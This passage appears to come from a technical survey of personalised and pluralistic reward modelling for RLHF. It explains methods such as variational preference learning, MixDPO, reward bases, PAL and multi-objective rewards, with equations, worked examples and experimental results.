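Wang and colleagues also compared the predicted distributions with real disagreement, using HelpSteer2 responses that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They measured how far, on average, probability would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the actual one. This distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every response.

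The model predicted separate peaks for 63.2% of responses that received both low and high ratings, and for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. It therefore detects some real disagreement, but it misses more than a third of the polarised responses and often predicts a split where people nearly agree.

Using the spread to choose between responses helped only slightly. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved best-of-n selection by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. On RMB, another benchmark, leaving out the most uncertain 30% of decisions raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points.

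### Variation in the strength of preferences

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model differences in how strongly people prefer one response to another. They extend direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let Δ be the amount by which log(π/π_ref) is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. DPO predicts the choice with probability σ(βΔ), so a larger β makes people's choices more predictable. MixDPO treats β as random and minimises

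−log E[σ(βΔ)],

where the average is over a log-normal or gamma distribution whose parameters it learns together with the policy. The idea comes from mixed logit models, which economists use to study choices such as how people travel.

The distribution of β can't represent people with opposite tastes. Since β is always positive, if the policy has raised B's probability relative to A's, B is more likely to win the comparison whatever the value of β. People can differ only in how consistently they choose B. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences and not their direction.

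The experiments used PRISM, a dataset of preferences from more than 1,500 people. Many of these preferences concern controversial topics. GPT-4-Turbo compared each policy's answers with those of the model before preference training. With Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, the win rate was 51.1% for DPO, 59.6% for the method with a log-normal distribution and 62.3% with a gamma distribution.

On Anthropic's data, the log-normal version gained about two points, but the gamma version fell from 69.3% to 58.2%, and from 71.6% to 54.9% with Llama-3.2-1B. The choice of distribution thus mattered more there than letting β vary.

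Imai and colleagues propose using the learned variance of β to measure how varied the preferences in a dataset are. This variance fell quickly on Anthropic's data and stayed higher on PRISM. But the loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a flexible policy could halve every β and double every Δ without changing the predicted choices, and the variance would fall to a quarter. DPL can rescale its means and standard deviations in the same way. The mean of β was also lower on Anthropic's data, which may explain part of the difference. Dividing the standard deviation of β by its mean would give a measure that doesn't depend on the scale.

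## Variational preference learning: a reward inferred for each user

A distribution of scores can show that people disagree about a response, but not which side a particular person is on. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed inferring this from a few comparisons the person has already made. In their method, variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder network maps those comparisons to a distribution over a vector z that summarises the person's taste. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so r(x, y, z) can score the same response differently for different people.

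The vector is hidden, or latent, because it never appears in the data and nobody decides in advance what its numbers mean. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, VPL doesn't need a fixed number of groups. It can also score responses for someone who wasn't an annotator, after they answer a few questions.

### Inferring a user's group

The three-response example gives a simple version of the inference. If people choose with Bradley–Terry noise, based on the values given for the two groups, someone in the larger group picks A over B with probability σ(0.5), or 62%, and someone in the smaller group does so with probability σ(−1), or 27%.

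Before a new user answers anything, the probability that they belong to the larger group is 0.60. If they choose A over B, Bayes' rule raises it to

(0.6 × 0.62) / (0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.27) ≈ 0.78.

Three such choices raise it to about 0.95, while a single choice of B over A lowers it to 0.44. A choice between B and C does not change it, because both groups pick B 62% of the time.

In VPL, z replaces the group. Because z is continuous, applying Bayes' rule exactly would mean averaging over every possible z. The encoder instead learns to approximate the result with a normal distribution, which should be wide after uninformative answers and narrow after consistent ones.

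### The training objective

Let D be one person's comparisons and p(z) the prior, the distribution of z before the person has answered anything. Given z, the probability of all the person's choices is the Bradley–Terry product

p(D | z) = Π σ(r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z)).

Since z is unknown, the model should maximise log ∫ p(D | z) p(z) dz, which is too expensive to compute. Multiplying and dividing by the encoder's distribution q(z | D) turns the integral into an average over q:

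log p(D) = log E_q[p(D | z) · p(z) / q(z | D)].

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log p(D) ≥ E_q[log p(D | z)] − KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z)).

Training maximises the right-hand side over the encoder and the reward model together. The two sides differ by the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior, so a better encoder narrows the gap.

The first term measures how well the model predicts the person's choices when it draws z from the encoder's distribution. The second penalizes that distribution for moving away from the prior, so the encoder should move away only if knowing more about the person improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. Developers usually multiply this penalty by a weight, written γ here. The penalty is separate from the KL penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point.

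### Rewards on a common scale

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of a user's rewards, so different values of z can produce rewards at very different levels. The gaps between a user's rewards can also vary in size. If a simulated user never makes mistakes, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so their final size depends on when training stops. Poddar and colleagues found that these differences in scale between users made it harder to train one policy for many users.

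Their remedy replaces each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to others:

s(x, y, z) = E_y′[σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z))].

This is a Borda score for one person, which always lies between 0 and 1. If we leave out comparisons of a response with itself, the larger group's scores for A, B and C in the three-response example become 0.68, 0.50 and 0.32, and the smaller group's become 0.32, 0.68 and 0.50. Adding a constant to a group's rewards no longer matters. But multiplying the larger group's rewards by ten would stretch its scores to almost 1, 0.5 and 0, so people who choose more consistently still get a wider range of scores.

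In the control experiments, the alternatives were 1,000 states drawn from recorded data. In a maze, the rescaled rewards beat the raw ones. Dividing by the mean reward failed badly, while dividing by the maximum worked reasonably well.

### One policy for many users

The policy also takes z as an input. For each recorded trajectory, training draws a z from the prior, scores the trajectory's states with the reward for that z, and gives the policy the same z. The policy therefore learns to behave differently for different tastes. To serve a new person without further training, the system asks them some questions, passes the answers through the encoder and gives the resulting z to the policy.

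Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised model could become sycophantic or adopt the aims of a malicious user. They suggest developers could name topics on which the model should not personalise its answers.

### Choosing the questions

Some questions reveal more than others about a user. In the three-response example, asking the user to compare A with B, or A with C, would provide about 0.09 bits of information about the user's group, and asking them to compare B with C would provide none. VPL searches for the set of questions whose answers would provide the most information about z.

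The search samples many candidate sets of two to eight questions. For each set, it runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers, from 4 patterns for two questions to 256 for eight, and calculates how much the answers would narrow the distribution of z. It treats all patterns as equally likely, which simplifies the calculation but can overrate a question that nearly everyone answers the same way. The search runs once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions.

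In the control experiments, the chosen questions needed half as many answers as random ones to reach the same performance, according to the paper's main text. The appendix reports a larger reduction, from about eight random questions to about two chosen ones. Poddar and colleagues suggest using the technique with language models but didn't test it there.

### Simulated control

The control experiments used four tasks, all with simulated users:

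- In a maze, users wanted the agent to reach one of two goals, or one of ten in a harder version.
- A robot arm had to put a box in one of two places on a table.
- A household robot had to put a bowl in one of five places, which users ranked in different orders.
- The same kind of robot had to tidy a kitchen, sorting objects by material for some users and by function for others.

The comparison methods were a single Bradley–Terry reward and both versions of DPL. Their policies converged on one goal in the maze and picked a location at random with the robot arm. VPL outperformed them on all four tasks, and in the maze it came close to a policy given each user's true goal. It still outperformed them in the bowl task with 100 users, each of whom had a different one of the 120 possible rankings of the five places.

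In the kitchen task, accuracy rose with the number of questions. Users agreed about where some objects belonged, so a few random questions might reveal nothing about how a user sorted the rest.

### Language models

For language, Poddar and colleagues trained reward models but no policies. A pretrained language model turned each prompt and response into a vector. A small network combined the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses in each comparison, and an attention layer, which can handle different numbers of comparisons, merged the results into a distribution over z. To train the encoder, they paired each labelled comparison with four or eight different selections of the same user's other answers.

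The experiments used two kinds of dataset. For Pets, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals, and two types of user agreed that birds were best and rabbits worst but disagreed about cats and dogs. The other datasets came from UltraFeedback, which contains responses scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Each simulated user judged responses by one of these qualities. UF-P-2 has two types of user, one judging by helpfulness and the other by honesty, and UF-P-4 has one type for each of the four qualities.

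The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly. The Llama-2-7B figures come from a single training run.

| Dataset and language model | Single reward | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, cats against dogs only (GPT-2) | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Pets, all comparisons (GPT-2) | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| UF-P-2 (GPT-2) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UF-P-4 (GPT-2) | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |
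| UF-P-2 (Llama-2-7B) | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |

VPL had information about the user that the other two models lacked. For UF-P-2, the researchers also removed every pair on which the two types of user agreed or had no preference. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone can't average more than 50% on the remaining pairs, and a single answer is in principle enough to identify the user's type. The result shows that the encoder can use information about the user when it is unusually easy to find.

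In the UltraFeedback experiments, VPL inferred z from two to eight answers to questions drawn from a fixed pool of 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama. It still beat the other methods when a quarter of those answers were wrong. With half of them wrong, the answers carried no information and VPL did no better than a single reward. On data from one type of user, VPL did no worse than a single reward, scoring 77.2% against 77.0%.

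The paper lists γ as 0.0001 for Pets and 0 for UltraFeedback. With γ = 0, there is no penalty for moving away from the prior, and nothing in training keeps the distribution of z wide when the answers are ambiguous. Its width is then a poor guide to how uncertain the model should be about the user. A z drawn from the prior might also not resemble any user, which would be a problem for training a policy.

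VPL needs an annotator identifier on every comparison, but the identifier only has to last for one session and is easy to record in new data. The small number of user types in the experiments is a more serious limitation. All the users were artificial and most datasets had two to five types, so an encoder could succeed by recognising a type it had already seen. Poddar and colleagues made their own data because there was no large dataset of comparisons from users with diverse preferences.

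### When training ignores z

The reward model can also learn to ignore z. If its predictions don't depend on z, encoding information about the user doesn't improve them, and the encoder can reduce the penalty in the second term to zero by outputting the prior every time. The reward model then receives random noise in place of z, which makes it even less likely to learn to use z. This failure, known as posterior collapse, reduces VPL to a single reward model.

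The incentive to use z can be weak. In the three-response example, even knowing a user's group with certainty removes only 0.09 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether they will choose A or B.

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found posterior collapse in VPL using Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested for it by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite preferences. On Pets, the encoder built on the smaller model reversed the sign of its mean and kept its variance the same. The encoder built on the larger model gave the same output for the real and imaginary users.

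They also counted active units, the coordinates of z whose mean varies noticeably between users. On UF-P-4, neither model had any active coordinates at any of the three values of γ they tried, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. On UF-P-2, both models collapsed at the smallest γ and worked better at the middle one, where about 90% of coordinates were active. A smaller γ weakens the penalty that pulls z towards the prior, so the penalty can't be the only cause of collapse. Kim and Kim also attribute it to noisy comparisons, which make the encoder unstable, and to a reward model that can predict most choices from the text alone.

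Active coordinates are no guarantee of useful ones. At the middle setting on UF-P-2, VPL scored 62.4% with the smaller model, and a single reward scored 62.3%. (These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. A single reward couldn't reach 62% if the two types of user disagreed on every pair, so this version of the dataset apparently includes pairs on which they agree.)

### Repairing the encoder

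Kim and Kim propose swap-guided preference learning (SPL), which makes three changes to VPL. The first adds a loss based on the imaginary opposite user:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)).

Here μ and ℓ are the mean and log-variance that the encoder outputs for the real user, μ_swap and ℓ_swap are those for the opposite user, and η sets the balance between the two parts of the loss. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction, which is impossible if the encoder outputs the same values for both users.

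The second change passes z through a series of steps that shift and rescale it, so its distribution no longer has to be normal. The part of the encoder's output that reverses when the choices are swapped controls the shifts, and the rest controls the rescaling. The third change uses z to rescale and shift each number in the response's vector, whereas VPL only appends z to that vector as an additional input.

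SPL didn't collapse in the main tests. On UF-P-4, it scored 61.6% with the smaller model and 62.2% with the larger one, compared with about 57% for VPL, DPL and a single reward. Its lead over the single reward was only about one point on UF-P-2, and also on UF-P-4 when users supplied two to four comparisons (58.1% against 56.9%).

It's less clear how much the swap loss contributes. Removing it lowered accuracy on UF-P-4 from 61.6% to 58.5% with the smaller model, but only from 62.2% to 62.1% with the larger one. Kim and Kim measured how well the models predict choices, again with artificial users, and didn't report results for policies trained on the rewards.

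Variational reward factorisation, a method from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), also keeps a distribution for each user, but builds the reward from components that all users share. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences, it reduced the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.240 for a Bradley–Terry model to 0.224. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.25, so even the better model predicted these users' choices only slightly better than chance. Its probabilities were better calibrated, with the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies falling from 0.084 to 0.027.

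### Personal rewards from anonymous comparisons

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, proposed a method that needs no annotator identifiers in its training data. Preference-PCA pluralistic learning (P3L) looks for directions in which behaviours differ, then asks each new user which directions they like. It has four steps:

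1. Train an encoder that turns a trajectory, a recording of what a robot or car did, into a vector φ. The encoder learns to give similar vectors to two partly hidden copies of the same trajectory and different vectors to different trajectories.
2. For each comparison in the crowd's data, subtract the rejected trajectory's vector from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few perpendicular directions w_i along which these differences vary most. Keep each direction and its opposite, since one person may like what another dislikes.
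3. Ask a new user to label some comparisons, and give each direction a weight k_i proportional to exp(average of log σ(w_i · (φ_chosen − φ_rejected))).
4. Use Σ k_i w_i · φ as the user's reward, and train a policy on it.

The method doesn't need identifiers, but it assumes that a person's reward is roughly linear in φ and that the directions in which the compared trajectories differ most include the ones that people care about. The developer also has to choose the number of directions.

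The crowd's choices have little influence on those directions. PCA uses the covariance matrix, which is the average of ddᵀ minus mmᵀ, where d is one difference vector and m is the average of them all. Reversing an annotator's choice changes d to −d but leaves ddᵀ the same, so individual choices affect the directions only through m, which is close to zero when people with opposite tastes cancel out. The encoder doesn't use the choices either. P3L can do without identifiers largely because it uses the crowd's data to learn how behaviours vary and learns about preferences from the new user.

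The new user must therefore answer more questions, between 15 and 250 in the experiments. Because the weights depend on an average, extra answers make them less noisy but don't concentrate them further on one direction. Suppose the two directions were the two groups' rewards in the three-response example. The larger group's reward would get a weight of 0.70 whether the user chose A over B once or three times. Bayes' rule, starting from equal probabilities, would give it a probability of 0.93 after three such choices.

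Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated driving, a robot arm reaching for targets, a humanoid robot and a kitchen robot. Each simulated user cared about one objective, such as speed or opening the microwave. A second version of P3L used annotator identifiers to train the encoder to give similar representations to trajectories that the same annotator had chosen. The table shows the average percentage of a new user's choices that each method predicted correctly.

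| Task | Answers from new user | Single reward | VPL | P3L with identifiers | P3L without identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 3 user types | 30 | 70.2 | 66.7 | 84.9 | 78.7 |
| Reaching, 4 user types | 60 | 54.7 | 52.0 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Humanoid, 5 user types | 250 | 76.3 | 74.9 | 88.3 | 77.9 |
| Kitchen, 2 user types | 15 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 100 | 90.4 |
| Kitchen, 3 user types | 90 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 84.1 | 82.7 |
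| Kitchen, 4 user types | 180 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 78.4 | 72.2 |

The anonymous version also worked for users with objectives that nobody in the training data had. In the reaching task, it predicted 94.3% of their choices after 30 answers, compared with 42.3% for VPL. These tests used only 15 comparisons per user, but the result fits the algebra, since the directions depend little on whose choices are in the training data.

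VPL never beat a single reward by more than half a point on these tasks, which may partly reflect how Kalra and colleagues set it up. On the humanoid task, they reduced the encoder's input to one comparison at a time because larger sets led to invalid numbers in z. They call this posterior collapse, but it is a numerical failure and not the collapse Kim and Kim describe. They also say that VPL requires a fixed number of answers, which isn't true of the version for language models.

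Rewards that predicted users' choices well did not always produce the behaviour users wanted. In the kitchen with two user types, anonymous P3L's rewards predicted 90% of choices, but policies trained on them completed the user's task 33% of the time. The success rate was 36% for VPL and 83% for P3L with identifiers. With four user types, the rates were 5% for anonymous P3L, 10% for VPL and 66% for P3L with identifiers. But in the reaching task, anonymous P3L's average true reward was 28.6, close to the 31.7 of P3L with identifiers and well above VPL's best result of 20.4.

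## Reward bases: a few shared reward functions, weighted for each user

In variational preference learning, a neural network determines how a user's hidden vector changes the reward. A simpler approach uses a weighted sum. All users share K learned reward functions v₁, …, v_K, called a reward basis, and the reward for user i is

r_i(x, y) = Σ w_ik · v_k(x, y),

where the weights w_ik are the user's own. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict which films or products a person will like. Imagine a table of rewards with a row for each user and a column for each response. Under this formula, every row is a combination of the same K rows, so the table has a rank of at most K. The annotators' comparisons cover only a tiny part of it, but the low rank makes one person's choices useful for predicting another's.

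A film service can learn separate numbers for each film, but there are too many possible prompts and responses to do the same for each of them. Each v_k is therefore a function that can score text that wasn't in its training data.

### What two bases can represent

In the three-response example, the two groups' rewards can serve as bases. The larger group's reward, v₁, scores A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the smaller group's, v₂, scores them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Weights of (1, 0) give v₁, and (0, 1) gives v₂. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) score A, B and C at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, which suits someone between the groups who ranks B first and A second.

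No blend with non-negative weights fits someone who values C at 1, A at 0.5 and B at 0, because both bases score B above C. Negative weights of (−1, −1) do fit, giving A, B and C scores of −1, −1.5 and −0.5. These are the person's values minus 1.5, and subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change how the options compare.

This works only because there are so few responses. Three responses have two independent gaps between their scores, and two weights can match any two gaps. Suppose we add a response D, which is C with a joke in it, and neither group cares about jokes. Both bases score D the same as C, so every weighted sum of them does too, and no weights can represent a person who prefers D for the joke.

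Two bases can produce at most n(n − 1) different rankings of n responses, not counting ties. That is enough for all 6 rankings of three responses, but for at most 12 of the 24 rankings of four and 90 of the 3.6 million rankings of ten.

### Fitting a new user's weights

Once training has fixed the bases, a new user needs only K weights. Each comparison becomes a list of K differences, d = v(x, y_w) − v(x, y_l), and the best weights minimise the sum of

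−log σ(w · d)

over the user's comparisons. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

When a user has given few answers, the weights need some constraint. If the user's only answer is choosing A over B, then d = (0.5, −1), and the loss keeps falling as w₁ rises and w₂ falls without limit. A penalty on large weights prevents this. Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one also prevents it, but the best fit is then (1, 0), which treats the user as certain to belong to the larger group, whereas Bayes' rule gave that a probability of only 0.78 after the same answer.

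### Training the bases

Three research groups proposed nearly the same model in March and April 2025. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call the bases reward features. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, call their version low-rank reward modelling. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call theirs PReF. All three need an annotator identifier on every training comparison.

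| | Reward features | LoRe | PReF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that computes the bases | Language model with 2 billion parameters | Linear layer on a frozen reward model | Language model with 0.5 billion parameters |
| Users' weights | Any numbers | Non-negative, sum to one | Any numbers, with a penalty on large ones |
| Number of bases | 32 in the main comparisons | 2 to 50, chosen by cross-validation | 6 or 8 |
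| Answers from a new user | 1 to 90 | About 4, 9 or 50 | 5 to 40 |

Training has to find the bases and the annotators' weights at the same time. The formula multiplies them, so the problem is no longer convex and the result can depend on the random starting values. Barreto and colleagues train everything together by gradient descent. Bose and colleagues make the problem smaller by using a frozen reward model to turn each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers and making each basis a linear function of them. With ten bases and 1,000 annotators, training has to learn roughly 51,000 parameters, compared with 2.4 million for their version of VPL.

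Shenfeld and colleagues found that random starting values made the results vary a lot, so they begin with a rough solution:

1. Put the choices in a matrix with a row for each annotator and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition then approximates the matrix with one of rank K, which gives initial weights for each annotator and K initial score gaps for each pair.
2. Train the network to reproduce those gaps.
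3. Refine the network and the weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the squared weights.

The first step requires different people to judge the same pairs, which few datasets provide. PRISM doesn't, so GPT-4o simulated its participants and produced 50 judgements per pair.

For a fixed budget of comparisons, Barreto and colleagues show that it helps to recruit more people. Suppose m annotators each make n comparisons. For a given model, the variance of the average training loss is

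(1/m) · (V_within/n + V_between),

where V_within is the variance of the loss within one person's comparisons and V_between is the variance of people's average losses. More comparisons per person reduce only the first term. If V_within is 0.09 and V_between is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.033 with ten people making 100 comparisons each, 0.014 with 100 people making ten each, and 0.010 with 1,000 people making one each.

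Collecting one comparison per annotator would minimise this variance but would be useless for learning the bases. If the weights can take any value, each annotator's weights could be set to fit a single comparison whatever the bases were.

### Results with simulated users

Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. They trained the model on 60 of these users and tested it on 500 new ones. They did not give the model the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features.

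With 32 features, it predicted 54.8% of a new user's choices after one answer, 58.9% after five, 70.5% after ten and 79.0% after 90. A single reward model predicted 62.6% without any answers from the user, so personalisation made the predictions worse when the user had given five answers or fewer.

Training with the identifiers improved accuracy. When the researchers fitted personal weights to features from a reward model trained on pooled data, accuracy after ten answers was only 62.9%. Two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were close to chance when given ten of the user's choices.

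Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM, which has eight responses to each prompt. Each simulated user's reward was a weighted sum of scores from the dataset's ten reward models, the form LoRe assumes. In the most diverse setting, LoRe predicted 93.3% of new users' choices after nine answers, compared with 86.4% for a single reward. All methods did well partly because each test pair consisted of a user's highest- and lowest-scored responses.

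A later comparison on the same dataset reversed this result. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, a single reward averaged 90.4% over training users and new ones, against 89.0% for LoRe and 87.7% for PReF. The single reward also beat both at the two lower levels of diversity. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, and the set-ups clearly differed, since the untrained reference model scored 59% in this comparison and 77% in LoRe's experiment. Still, the reversal shows that LoRe's advantage over a single reward depends on experimental details.

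PReF's simulated users each had two traits, such as preferring concise or humorous answers. For each user, it picks the next question according to the answers so far. It chooses the pair with the largest value of dᵀH⁻¹d, where

H = Σ σ′(w · d_s) · d_s d_sᵀ + λI

adds up what earlier questions s have revealed about the weights, σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The value is large when a question tests a combination of weights that earlier questions have left uncertain. In the three-response example, PReF would compare A with one of the other responses and then with the other. On the simulated version of PRISM, 15 chosen questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

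### Results with real people

Bose and colleagues also used choices by real people. The Reddit data comes from 40 paid annotators who compared summaries, and the PRISM data comes from 1,286 participants. They held out half of each group as new users. The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Answers per new user | Single reward | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
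|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

The gain on the Reddit data is modest. The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four answers per person, given that reward features needed five to ten answers to overtake a single reward. A weighted sum of linear functions is linear, so if everyone had the same weights, LoRe would be the same kind of model as the single reward. Testing LoRe on PRISM with the same weights for everyone would show how much of the gain comes from personal weights.

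Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in technical fields at Harvard and MIT. The method had learned its bases from the simulated users' data. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, which the method used to learn their weights, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalised one. The personalised answers won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some volunteers chose them almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent.

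The personalised answer was always a revision of the ordinary one. GPT-4o wrote many revisions with random combinations of traits, and the learned reward picked one for the volunteer. Some volunteers may have preferred the personalised answer only because it had been revised. A comparison with revisions picked for somebody else would separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of revision.

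Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of people, since each had been trained on human preferences. They trained on all but one of these models, then used 50 comparisons to predict the choices of the one left out. Reward features matched or beat a single reward in most cases. But the researchers had kept only the pairs on which at least three models differed from the majority, so the test overstates how often personalisation matters.

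### PAL: people and responses in one space

Someone may prefer answers of medium length to both shorter and longer ones. In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal-point model for such preferences. It places people and options in the same space, and each person prefers the options closest to their ideal point.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply this to reward models. A small network f places each response in the space, and user i's reward is the negative squared distance from the user's ideal point a_i:

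r_i(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_i)‖², where a_i = Σ w_ik · p_k.

The K prototypes p_k are ideal points that all users share, and each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one. Training starts with random prototypes and weights. Each training step takes a batch of comparisons, computes the users' ideal points and their distances to both responses, then adjusts the network, prototypes and weights so that the chosen response is closer. For a new user, only the weights change. Before that user has answered anything, their weights can start at the average of the training users' weights.

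A second version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and uses the angle between vectors instead of the distance. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of a reward basis.

The first version is closely related too. Suppose the method mixed the prototypes after applying f instead of before, and write q_k for f(p_k). Because the weights sum to one,

−‖f − Σ w_k q_k‖² = −Σ w_k ‖f − q_k‖² + constant,

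where the constant is the same for every response and cancels in comparisons. Each prototype would then define one basis, the negative squared distance to q_k. Ideal points therefore don't necessarily represent more tastes than a reward basis does, but they build in the assumption that people prefer responses near a favourite.

The three-response example fits on a line, with A at 0, B at 2 and C at 3. An ideal point at 0 gives the larger group's ranking, and one at 2 gives the smaller group's. If those are the two prototypes, the model can only place users' ideal points between 0 and 2. A user whose ideal point is 3 ranks C first, but the closest the model can place them is 2, where B ranks first. Barreto and colleagues note that PAL can't represent people whose ideal points lie outside the region spanned by the prototypes.

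Chen and colleagues report that small networks on top of existing models were about as accurate as much larger reward models. They tested on summaries, generated images and a partly artificial dataset of personas. They also argue that existing preference datasets hide diversity because annotators follow rigid instructions about what counts as good.

PAL has done less well in its competitors' tests. On PRISM, it scored 70.8% for people in the training data, nearly the same as LoRe, but 59.0% for new people. On PReF's simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues report 59% for PAL after ten answers, 80% for VPL and 83% for PReF. (Their text describes these figures as a measure of how well each method predicts choices, but the table's caption calls them win rates.)

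### What the bases mean and how many to use

A basis may look like a human criterion, such as politeness, but the comparisons don't determine the bases uniquely. In the three-response example, we could replace v₁ and v₂ with their sum and their difference:

- The sum scores A, B and C at 1, 1.5 and 0.5.
- The difference, v₁ − v₂, scores them at 1, −0.5 and −0.5.

The larger group's reward is half the sum plus half the difference, and the smaller group's is half the sum minus half the difference. Every prediction stays the same, but one basis looks like general quality and the other like the disagreement between the groups. Any invertible mixing of the bases also leaves the predictions unchanged, provided the weights change to compensate. Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one rules out some of these alternatives, but usually not all.

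Shenfeld and colleagues therefore labelled the directions along which the bases' scores varied most, rather than the bases themselves. They showed GPT-4 the responses at both ends of each direction and asked how they differed. GPT-4's labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", were close to the traits the researchers had built into the simulated users. Real people's tastes may not separate into such distinct traits. A developer who needs components with clear meanings can name them in advance and train each one separately.

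If there are too few bases, people with different tastes get similar rewards. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many, the model may effectively become a separate reward model for each annotator, with little that new users can share. Extra bases also mean more weights to estimate from each new user's answers.

LoRe uses cross-validation to choose the number of bases that best predicts choices held out from training. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six bases when each new user gave 40 answers. The singular values of their preference matrix levelled off at about the same number, so plotting them may give a good first guess. For reward features, 32 or more worked best even though the simulated users cared about only 13 properties, probably because the learned features captured those properties imperfectly.

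### People unlike the annotators

Reward bases can represent a new user whose combination of tastes no annotator had, as long as the bases cover each taste. When Barreto and colleagues drew the annotators and new users from different distributions, reward features lost some accuracy, but a single reward lost much more.

A taste is harder to capture if few or none of the annotators had it. If no annotator cared about jokes, nothing in the data trains the bases to separate C from D. If a few did, a small set of bases may still miss that taste, because training fits the variation that explains the most choices.

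Good results for the annotators may not carry over to new users. In the later comparison on PersonalLLM, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for training users but 81.1% for new ones, well below the single reward's 90.5%. The new users came from the same distribution as the training users, so accuracy could be even lower for people with unfamiliar tastes.

The fit may not show the problem, because logistic regression returns weights for every user. With 32 unrestricted weights and ten answers, some set of weights can usually fit every answer perfectly, even if the user chose at random. A developer can hold back some answers and check whether the fitted reward predicts them better than the pooled reward does, but this requires asking each user more questions.

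## Multi-objective rewards: separate scores for named qualities

Instead of learning a reward basis from users' choices, a developer can name some qualities in advance, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, and train a score r_k for each. The scores usually combine in a weighted sum,

r_w(x, y) = Σ w_k · r_k(x, y).

Each score in this sum measures a quality of the response, not how much a group of people likes it. Suppose that A, B and C in the three-response example score 1, 0.5 and 0 for detail, and 0, 1 and 0.5 for caution. Everyone could accept these scores and still disagree about which response is best, because the larger group cares only about detail and the smaller group only about caution. Someone who weights detail by w and caution by 1 − w values A at w and B at 1 − w/2, so they prefer A if w is above two thirds and B if it is below.

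A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy does better on one quality without doing worse on another. Always producing A is Pareto-optimal, and so is always producing B, but always producing C is not, because B scores higher on both qualities. The Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front, and the weights determine which one a person should get.

### Separate models for helpfulness and safety

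*Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models that Meta trained for its chat models, one mainly on comparisons of helpfulness and the other mainly on comparisons of safety. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of annotators' choices and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety test, the safety model predicted 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap was wider, 94.3% to 89.9%, on the safety-test pairs where annotators had called one response significantly better.

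Both models give scores between 0 and 1, and Meta combined them with a rule instead of a weighted sum:

- If the prompt carries a tag for possible danger, or the safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

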